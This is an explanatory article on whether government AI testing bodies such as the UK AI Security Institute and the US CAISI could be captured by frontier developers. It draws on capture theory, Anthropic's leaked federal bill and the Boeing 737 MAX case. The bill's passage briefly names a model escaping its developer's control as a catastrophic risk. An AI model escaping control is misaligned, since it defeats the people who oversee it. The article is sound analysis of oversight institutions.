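# Detecting and limiting capture of AI safety regulators by frontier developers

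## Regulatory capture and the bodies that oversee frontier AI

Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer the public body that oversees them away from the public interest and toward their own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and power companies. It now matters for a handful of small government bodies that test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually with the permission of the companies that build them. For 17 days in autumn 2026, one of these bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lost early access to new American models because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold them back. AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and it regained access only when Washington changed course.

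The White House made that request for its own reasons, so the episode was not capture by industry. But it showed that a body that needs permission to run tests can lose that permission, which ordinarily comes from the companies being tested.

### Stigler's theory

People complained that regulators served the industries they regulated before there was a theory of regulatory capture. Two early accounts described this as the decay of a sound institution. Samuel Huntington, a political scientist, argued in 1952 that the US Interstate Commerce Commission had come to depend on the railways for political support and issued rulings that benefited them in return. Three years later, Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory commissions have a life cycle in which they start out vigorous and slowly come to protect the industry.

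George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, dropped that assumption in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. Industries want it because the state can use coercive powers that firms lack to take money from taxpayers, keep rivals out of a market and forbid price cuts. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. Stigler allowed that some regulation hurts the industry it falls on, but held that an industry generally acquires its regulation and gets most of the benefit, so an agency can favor the industry without anyone corrupting it later.

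An industry might ask for a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer limits on entry to a subsidy, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided from 1938 which airlines could fly which routes in the United States. Stigler observed that it had not allowed a single new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) since then. A Senate subcommittee later counted 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974, and no approvals. The pattern is more telling than any single refusal, which might have had a good reason.

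Passengers paid for this in higher fares, and Stigler argues that they didn't object because learning about a policy takes time. Someone who overpays by a few dollars a ticket has little reason to study route certificates, but an airline whose profits depend on them employs people to study them full-time.

Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. Limits were looser in states with many farm trucks, in states where long railway journeys meant that trucks competed less with the railways, and in states with better roads. Competition between interest groups would produce the first two patterns, while the third is what a highway engineer would recommend. The evidence is weak by modern standards, since it consists only of correlations for one policy across a few dozen states,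 but it showed that suspicions about regulators' motives could be tested against data.

The theory had trouble explaining the end of airline regulation, its own best example. In 1978 Congress freed the airlines to choose their routes and fares, over the objections of most of the large carriers, and the board closed a few years later. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman had already softened the theory in 1976. He argued that politicians weigh the industry's support against consumers' anger, so the industry rarely gets everything it wants and can lose ground when that anger grows. Peltzman's version applies better to AI because the public is paying attention.

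### Frontier developers and pre-deployment testing

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Because these models are general-purpose, nobody, including the developer, knows in advance everything a new one can do. A model trained to write software, for example, may turn out to be good at breaking into it. Developers test their models to find out what they can do. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders do the same kind of testing before the developer releases the model.

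Pre-launch testing usually begins with a voluntary access agreement between the developer and the testing body. Days or weeks before launch, the developer gives the testers access to a near-final version of the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off so that they can see what it is capable of without them. The testers give it tasks in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts. They also attack the safeguards to try to get answers that the model should refuse. Then they send their findings to the developer, who decides what to fix and whether to launch.

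In an early case from late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that they could routinely get around the built-in safeguards they examined by using publicly known attack methods. The institutes published this finding in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. No rule required Anthropic to wait for publication before releasing it.

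Governments set up their own testing bodies because the companies had nearly all of the relevant expertise. These bodies, generally called AI safety institutes, are government units that test advanced models and advise on their risks, usually without power to compel or forbid anything. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name in February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. AISI is the most established. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses it, says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI reports having over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and uses its access to models for recruitment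 as well as testing, advertising "priority access to top models" to potential recruits.

The American counterpart has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The new name came with a shift of emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The name changed again in 2026, and the centre's page on the website of its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.

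CAISI also works by agreement with developers. In the first half of 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research (*Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, CDO Magazine, 2026). These built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit directives from the Secretary of Commerce.

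ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. It can buy the cars from a dealer, but an unreleased AI model is not for sale, so testers have to ask the developer for access.

An institute can test some models without the developer's permission. Certain developers, many of them Chinese, publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test it. CAISI has assessed two of these models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. AISI found that both performed about as well at hacking tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost all its agreements could still test open models, and could buy ordinary access to closed ones after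 their release. But it would lose the chance to test closed models before release, when a warning can still change the product.

### Three bodies and their powers

The table compares AISI and CAISI with the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and has a statutory basis. The entries are current as of early December 2026 unless they give another date.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
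|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | DSIT | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Government decision; no statute of its own | Executive decision; voluntary agreements | Commission decision of January 2024; AI Act of 2024 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | No firm figure; "tiny", according to ABC News | More than 125 (2025) |
| Budget | Roughly $80 million a year, inferred from the ratio in ABC News | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
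| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Power to block a release | None | None | No approval stage before release; the Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The Act's timetable gives the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models only from August 2026, so the right-hand column describes law more than practice. It still differs widely from the other two columns, since a developer risks a fine if it denies access to the AI Office and bad publicity if it denies access to AISI.

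CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. One director lasted only days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News found that the centre still had no permanent leader.

The chain of command above Raman has also changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying an account in The Information, described a plan under which three senior CAISSI officials would move and report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Within six weeks the plan was partly out of date, because the administration replaced Cairncross in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*).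 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and already the president's AI coordinator, was to run the cyber office until the Senate could confirm a successor (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). CAISSI formally answers to the Commerce Department, but it is hard to say who could actually tell its staff to drop a test or soften a finding, and anyone looking for industry influence would need to know.

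CAISI's mandate raises a separate problem because it combines testing AI models with promoting the American industry that makes them. NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. It tasks CAISI with testing American models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, but also with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting and licensing nuclear reactors, and Congress split it in two in 1974. When an official's job includes promotion, going easy on a company may simply be following instructions. This makes capture harder to identify, because capture requires that the company's own efforts influenced the official.

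### Why "regulator" is a loose word here

A regulator in the ordinary sense makes or enforces binding rules, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did when it refused airlines routes. The AI Office is the only one of the three bodies in the table that comes close to this definition. AISI calls itself a research organisation. CAISI writes voluntary standards and runs evaluations, and the executive order behind the current American approach asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require it.

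Government testers belong in a discussion of capture because their findings reach people who do have power. Earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) contrasts this step with Trump's repeated dismissals of binding safety requirements. Neither measure came from CAISSI, but officials who take such steps need to know what a model can do, and they will rely on the developer if government testers cannot tell them.

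A developer has reason to care what the testers write. A harsh report could delay a launch, worry corporate customers or give legislators a case for a binding law, while a mild one is good advertising. Stigler's framework only partly fits this situation. The airline board could refuse licences to new airlines, as the established airlines wanted. AISI and CAISI don't issue licences, but they can supply reassurance, which may keep stricter rules away. If a legislature made testing a condition of release, the requirement could also restrict entry, because compliance would cost less for companies that already had agreements and experienced staff than for newcomers. The theory predicts this, but nothing in the record so far confirms it.

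A body that cannot forbid anything may still be captured, because it is easy to influence. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, far less than any frontier developer spends, and it needs those developers' cooperation to do its central task. Developers do have less reason to capture such a body, and a company with a limited lobbying budget would probably spend most of it on legislators.

The evidence of capture is mixed. Critics told ABC News that CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House could lead officials to change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. This suggests that the company is not trying to weaken its examiner, though a developer may also prefer one familiar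 federal tester to differing state laws.

Published test results would help to settle the matter, but they have become scarce. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. The centre still produces guidance. NIST lists a new CAISSI document on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how far AI adds to what people can do, open for comment until February 2027. Such guidance explains how tests should be run, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether CAISSI judged a particular American model strictly or leniently, or whether the developer took any notice.

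## What counts as capture and what only resembles it

Suppose a government tester examines a new model, reports no serious danger, and the developer launches on schedule. The mild report could be explained by industry influence, a safe model, a shortage of time, or a minister who wanted to avoid trouble. People use "capture" for several of these explanations, and the evidence they need depends on which one they mean.

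### A definition and a standard of proof

The most exacting definition comes from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss. They hold that an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly steers the rules, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and toward its own. A single lenient decision therefore doesn't count as capture. The definition covers legislatures as well as agencies because it includes both the rules and their application. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, notes that Carpenter separates "statutory" capture, which affects the law an agency works under, from "agency" capture, which affects the agency's own behaviour.

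Carpenter and Moss were strict because they thought scholars had accepted weak evidence for decades. One often-cited example was an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, to a railway president who was considering a campaign to repeal the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney advised against it. He wrote that the new commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Huntington and Bernstein both relied on this letter, although it records only what an interested lawyer expected the commission to do.

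Stigler's method had a different flaw. He advised researchers to find out who gained from a regulation and infer its true purpose from that. But as the economist Roger Noll objected in 1989, every regulation redistributes income, so researchers will always find someone who gained.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

1. A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
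2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward what the industry wants.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Hardly any alleged case of regulatory capture meets the standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest among American agencies, but even there they call proof of the airlines' part in the capture "elusive". Quick proof is therefore unlikely for an AI safety institute that is three years old and publishes little.

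### Degrees and directions of capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. It is weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be with none. A hypothetical testing programme might cost £20 million a year and, without industry influence, prevent £100 million of harm. If industry influence cut the harm prevented to £50 million, the capture would be weak, because the public would still gain £30 million. If it cut the figure to £10 million, the capture would be strong, because the programme would cost £10 million more than the harm it prevented.

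The distinction between strong and weak capture concerns results, so an agency run by an official who cared only about pleasing the industry might still be weakly captured. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter defines strong capture slightly differently, as industry in effect writing and carrying out the policy. The essay's example of weak capture is the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices.

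Even an advisory body with a small budget could do net damage through false reassurance. If customers and legislators became less cautious because a government tester had examined a model, and the tester had learned to avoid finding problems, the public might be safer with no tester.

Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make the rules or their enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They think much of the alarm about capture in recent decades concerns this corrosive kind. One of their examples is preemption, the use of national law to override state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and savings institutions they supervised. Abolishing a regulator would not cure corrosive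 capture, because the industry wanted weaker oversight to begin with.

### Objections to the definition

People disagree about what the public interest is, and AI makes the disagreement worse. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. The experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who puts innovation or national competitiveness first could welcome a mild test report that someone else regards as a betrayal.

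Carpenter and Moss ask only that anyone alleging capture commit to an account of the public interest and defend it. In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests statutes as one benchmark, because elected politicians passed them. Capture is then a departure from statutory intent in the industry's favour. This benchmark works reasonably well for the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, but badly for AISI, which has no statute of its own, and for CAISI, which is instructed both to test American developers and to promote them. A test plan might be a better benchmark for those two. If testers write down in advance which results would count as dangerous, outsiders can see whether they later relax that standard.

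The requirement of intent attracts more criticism. Companies seldom record plans to work against the public, and their staff may sincerely believe they are not doing so. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring intent may cause them to miss real cases, but they consider false diagnoses far more common. The drawback is clearest with cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook through common backgrounds and relationships. Suppose an institute hires most of its testers from frontier developers, and they all tend to trust their old colleagues' safeguards. However much this trust distorted the testing, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture unless the developers had set out to produce it.

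In a 2006 literature review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture much more broadly, as the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, including taxes. He also gave a narrow definition, which covers only regulated monopolies that come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Kiesling, in *What is Regulatory Capture?*, quotes a similarly loose definition from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, in which special interests co-opt policymakers "to further their own ends". Neither of these broad definitions requires harm to the public. A developer that persuaded an institute to repair a faulty test would have affected state action in its own interest, but it would be odd to call that capture.

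Wei and colleagues take a middle position. They require an outcome against the public interest and an identifiable mechanism through which industry influence produced it, but not proof of intent. This threshold is sensible for precautions, since a government can restrict job offers to its testers without proving that anyone made one in bad faith. Accusing a particular institute or company is more serious, so the stricter standard, which requires proof of intent, is fairer there.

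Capture is also hard to identify because an industry can want what the public wants. Carpenter warns in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that when agency decisions match an industry's wishes, the match may reflect ordinary representation or an overlap between public and private interests. Wansley (2015) also notes that regulation that raises public welfare can still disproportionately benefit certain private interests. For example, developers and the public both gain when a tester finds a dangerous flaw before criminals do. A regulator's agreement with developers in such a case reveals little about whether the regulator is captured. The informative cases are those where the interests diverge, such as when a finding would delay a profitable launch.

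### When developers ask for rules

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, named this overlap "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument that the bootleggers could not have made themselves.

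A similar coalition supported American clean-air law. Amendments in 1977 led regulators to require new coal-fired power stations to remove a set share of the sulphur from their emissions, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to deprive their western rivals of the advantage of a cleaner product. Yandle's idea explains why such rules pass, but not whether they are good for the public, since Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness whoever profits from it.

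Large AI developers can look like both parties at once. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025), treats safety rules as a possible route to capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against laws written for particular technologies. Because such laws benefit a few organised firms and spread the costs across everyone else, Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson proposes relying instead on general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud.

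Two columnists from opposite political camps raised related worries in September 2026. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business does not need to capture the regulations because it created them. This is partly a dispute about what "capture" means. Stigler originally claimed that industries acquire regulation from the start, and Carpenter and Moss's definition covers law as well as its application, so an industry can capture a rule by writing it. Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that the rule harms the public.

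Developers argue that their products could cause catastrophes and that a company that is careful alone is at a competitive disadvantage. A rule that binds every leading developer removes that disadvantage. This argument serves the developers' interests, but it can also be correct. One test is who bears the cost of the rule. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. A company's support for a rule that burdens the company itself and spares most start-ups is poor evidence of a plan to shut out small rivals. Support for a licence that every newcomer had to obtain, at a fixed cost that only large firms could easily afford, would be better evidence.

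In "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use safety techniques and evaluations to avoid regulation, partly by drawing officials toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Wei and colleagues found some support for this view in 17 interviews with experts in early 2024. Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules, more than excessive ones. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

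Together, these arguments can become impossible to refute, because critics can say a company wants to exclude rivals if it supports a safety rule and wants to escape oversight if it opposes one. Accusers can also have their own interests. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations of capture by companies are sincere, and their examples include statements from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A critic can make an accusation refutable by first describing a rule that a public-spirited developer would support, and then checking what the company does.

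### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which allowed a comparison of this kind. Anthropic had long presented itself as the developer most in favour of regulation, but it was soon on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026) describes the bill's main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend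 a model. Independent evaluators would check the developers' models and could take payment from the developers if the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would require the court to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out, not the harm of leaving the model alone.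 Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces, with objections, a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He said the damage thresholds came from Californian law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said it needed protection against abuse, but not a bar so high that the government would never use it. He promised to revise the section on state laws to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

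Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argues that courts can reasonably weigh ordinary workplace hazards case by case, but some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model before arguing about it. He also notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

A critic could easily meet the first of Carpenter and Moss's conditions here, for instance by arguing that the public interest requires a government able to stop a catastrophically dangerous model in time. Anthropic could reply that the public also needs protection from officials who misuse that power. The company had some reason to say so, because the government had stopped it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Hashim reads the bill as a company's attempt to defend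 itself against a capricious executive branch.

The circulating draft did not meet the second condition because it had not changed any policy. Congress had not passed it, and no agency had applied it. At most, it is evidence of attempted capture.

Industry action is usually the hardest thing to document, but it is plain here, though the intent behind it is less so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text. This makes it harder to treat the draft as the whole company's settled purpose. It does not excuse the draft, since staff who speak for a company in Congress can influence policy even if their chief executive hasn't read what they wrote.

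If Congress passed the draft unchanged, there would be a serious case for calling it statutory capture, of the corrosive kind. The provisions that angered critics would override stricter state laws, much as the banking regulators overrode state mortgage laws, and would make it harder to stop a model. The critics' main complaints do not concern the exclusion of smaller rivals. This evidence fits Yew and Judge's account of what large developers want better than it fits the older fear of entry barriers.

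### Orders from the White House

Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House official explained the plan to move three senior officials there by citing problems of coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

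According to the public record, the initiative came from inside the government. An elected president's staff may direct an executive agency, and they might do so badly or for partisan reasons without any company having asked them to. Political control can also hurt developers, as the restriction on Anthropic's foreign releases did, so it would make little sense to call that order capture by the AI industry.

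The new reporting line could still become a channel for capture. In Stigler's theory, politicians supply what industries demand, so a developer that wanted a milder finding might have more success lobbying the White House than the testers. Carpenter and Moss are slower to suspect capture when elected politicians weaken regulation openly, because voters can respond. That reasoning applies less to informal instructions that voters never see. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence that a developer sought a change through the White House and that the centre's findings or test plans then moved in the direction the developer wanted. Two anonymous accounts of the reporting line are not evidence of either, but they are a good reason to ask for the records.

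### A tester that misses a danger

If CAISSI tested a model and found nothing alarming, and the model later helped an amateur break into a hospital network, the developer would have benefited from the mistake. That alone would not show that the centre was captured, though many people would say it was. Wei and colleagues exclude policy failures in which companies played no part, and Carpenter and Moss list mistakes and coincidence among the innocent reasons an industry may benefit from its regulator. The centre has a small budget and could miss a danger simply because it had too few people to look for it.

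The explanation changes if developers helped cause the shortage. An industry that lobbied to keep its examiner underfunded, knowing it would then miss things, would be practising corrosive capture even if it never contacted the testers. OpenAI's public support for more funding is some evidence against this, but it doesn't show what other developers or their trade associations ask for in private.

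A developer could also cause the failure directly, by handing over the model two days before launch or by withholding the version without safeguards. More money could not have solved that problem, so blaming the tester's budget would be an excuse. An inquiry into the hospital break-in would need to compare the access the testers requested with the access the developer gave them, and find out whether anyone at the centre noticed the gap and chose not to mention it.

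## How overseers come to favour the companies they oversee

Officials who favour a company usually do so because they may later work for it, because it is the only source of the facts they need, or because it funds their budget. Sometimes they also like and admire its staff. Bribes are seldom the reason. Each of these influences has a well-documented case in aviation, pharmaceuticals or banking. AI has no comparable case yet, because its testing bodies are only a few years old and publish little.

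### The next job

Companies pay technical specialists far more than governments do, and an official who expects to leave one day can usually guess who might be hiring. Even without an offer, the official knows that a reputation for being difficult could put off an employer, and so lets a doubtful point pass or picks the gentler of two defensible readings. The case file will look the same as if the official had judged the matter honestly. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) quotes J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who thought that an officer managing military contracts might spoil a second career after retirement by taking "too strong a hand" with a contractor.

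In 2002 Darleen Druyun, one of the US Air Force's most senior procurement officials, was negotiating a plan to lease about 100 refuelling tankers from Boeing, worth more than $20 billion, while discussing a job with Boeing's chief financial officer. Boeing, which had already given jobs to her daughter and her daughter's fiancé, hired her in January 2003 on a salary of $250,000. When Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2004, she still maintained that the job talks had not harmed the Air Force. After failing a lie-detector test, she admitted that she had agreed to a higher price than she thought right, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She went to prison for nine months.

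Druyun bought aircraft and did not regulate them, but her confession makes the case unusually clear. Before she confessed, investigators had a job offer and a high price, each of which could have had an innocent explanation. Most suspected cases never produce stronger evidence than that. The prospect of a job in industry can also make officials stricter, because companies pay well for people who know the rules and have a reputation for enforcing them. Economists have used career records to test whether the incentive to be lenient or the incentive to be strict is stronger.

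The AI examples so far mostly concern what people did after leaving office. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. O co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act. Another interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Neither story shows an official treating a future employer leniently while still in office. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, keeps a running record of such moves in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). A list like this can help investigators choose which decisions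 to examine, but it doesn't show how the officials made them.

The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much the revolving door matters in AI. Two did not yet consider it a major issue. A third compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry and likely to remain so. The comparison fits AISI, which recruits senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who could easily return to those companies if they leave.

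### The price of silence

A company that offers its regulator a job is in effect making a payment, and Laffont and Tirole worked out how much a firm would pay to have evidence hidden. Their model, published in final form in 1991, has a regulated firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which relies on the agency for information. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. If they are low and Congress doesn't know, the firm keeps profit that Congress would otherwise have recovered for the public. The agency investigates, and with some probability it finds proof of the true costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found and report that the search failed.

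Suppose that hiding the proof is worth 10 to the firm, in millions of dollars. That is the firm's stake. The firm cannot get all of that value to the official, because a bribe risks prosecution, and a dinner or a future job may be worth less to the official than it costs the firm. If every unit of benefit that reaches the official costs the firm 1.25, the best offer it can afford is:

10 ÷ 1.25 = 8

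Congress can defeat this offer by paying the agency a reward of at least 8, but only when it discloses the damaging fact. Congress then recovers 10 from the firm, so the government still gains 2 after paying a reward of 8. Congress can also make favours more expensive for the firm, for instance by restricting gifts and later employment. If each unit of favour cost the firm 2, its best offer would fall to 5.

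Congress can instead shrink the stake, the response Laffont and Tirole emphasise in their 1991 article. With a stake of 5 and the original cost of 1.25, the firm can offer only 4. For a regulated monopoly, this means letting the firm keep less of what it saves by cutting costs. The firm then has less to hide, but it also has less reason to become efficient, and the public bears that loss even if no official ever takes a favour.

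In Laffont and Tirole's model, when Congress responds well to the threat of capture, no corrupt deal takes place, and the only trace an investigator could find is a set of blunter rules. Laffont and Tirole compare the deals that outsiders can see to the tip of an iceberg. They also find that a powerful firm may end up worse off than a weak one, because Congress tightens the rules in anticipation.

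Laffont and Tirole's model covers favours other than cash, such as future jobs, friendships, and campaign contributions to politicians who have influence over the agency. It also includes refraining from public criticism of the agency, which costs a company almost nothing. A small institute that depends on political goodwill might value that restraint highly.

If a damaging test result would delay an AI launch and cost the developer $50 million, the same arithmetic gives a maximum offer of $40 million, four times the annual budget of the American testing centre. No government will pay testers rewards on that scale. Reducing how much a developer loses from a damaging finding looks more practical. A finding that leads to a repaired safeguard costs the developer less than one that stops the launch, so the developer has less reason to want it hidden. But if every finding had mild consequences,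 developers would also have less reason to build safe models.

Two of the theoretical model's assumptions fit AI testing badly. The first is that the agency's evidence is hard proof. Judging whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon leaves room for honest disagreement, and an official can slant that judgement without hiding anything. The second is that Congress wants the truth. If the politicians who receive a test report would rather have good news, they won't reward anyone for bringing them bad news.

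### Facts that only the company has

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency learns a fact damaging to the company and then decides what to do with it. But some of the officials who most needed to know such a fact at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, never learned it.

The FAA employs too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate. Under a scheme the FAA created in 2005, a manufacturer's own employees examine the company's designs and approve many of them on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, about 45 FAA staff oversaw around 1,500 of these employees. Delegation tends to lead to more delegation, because the agency's own engineers get less practice and find it harder to question what the company tells them.

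Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The first design moved part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, in unusual high-speed conditions. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not.

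The FAA's training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a strong interest in keeping the training requirements light, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator time. Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

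The training officials seem to have been deceived rather than captured. The case for capture rests on earlier events. Aircraft makers had lobbied for wider delegation, and Congress had pressed the FAA to make fuller use of it. A House committee that investigated the crashes also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did FAA work perceived undue pressure. But American airlines had achieved a very good safety record under the same system, and having government engineers check everything would have been slow and expensive.

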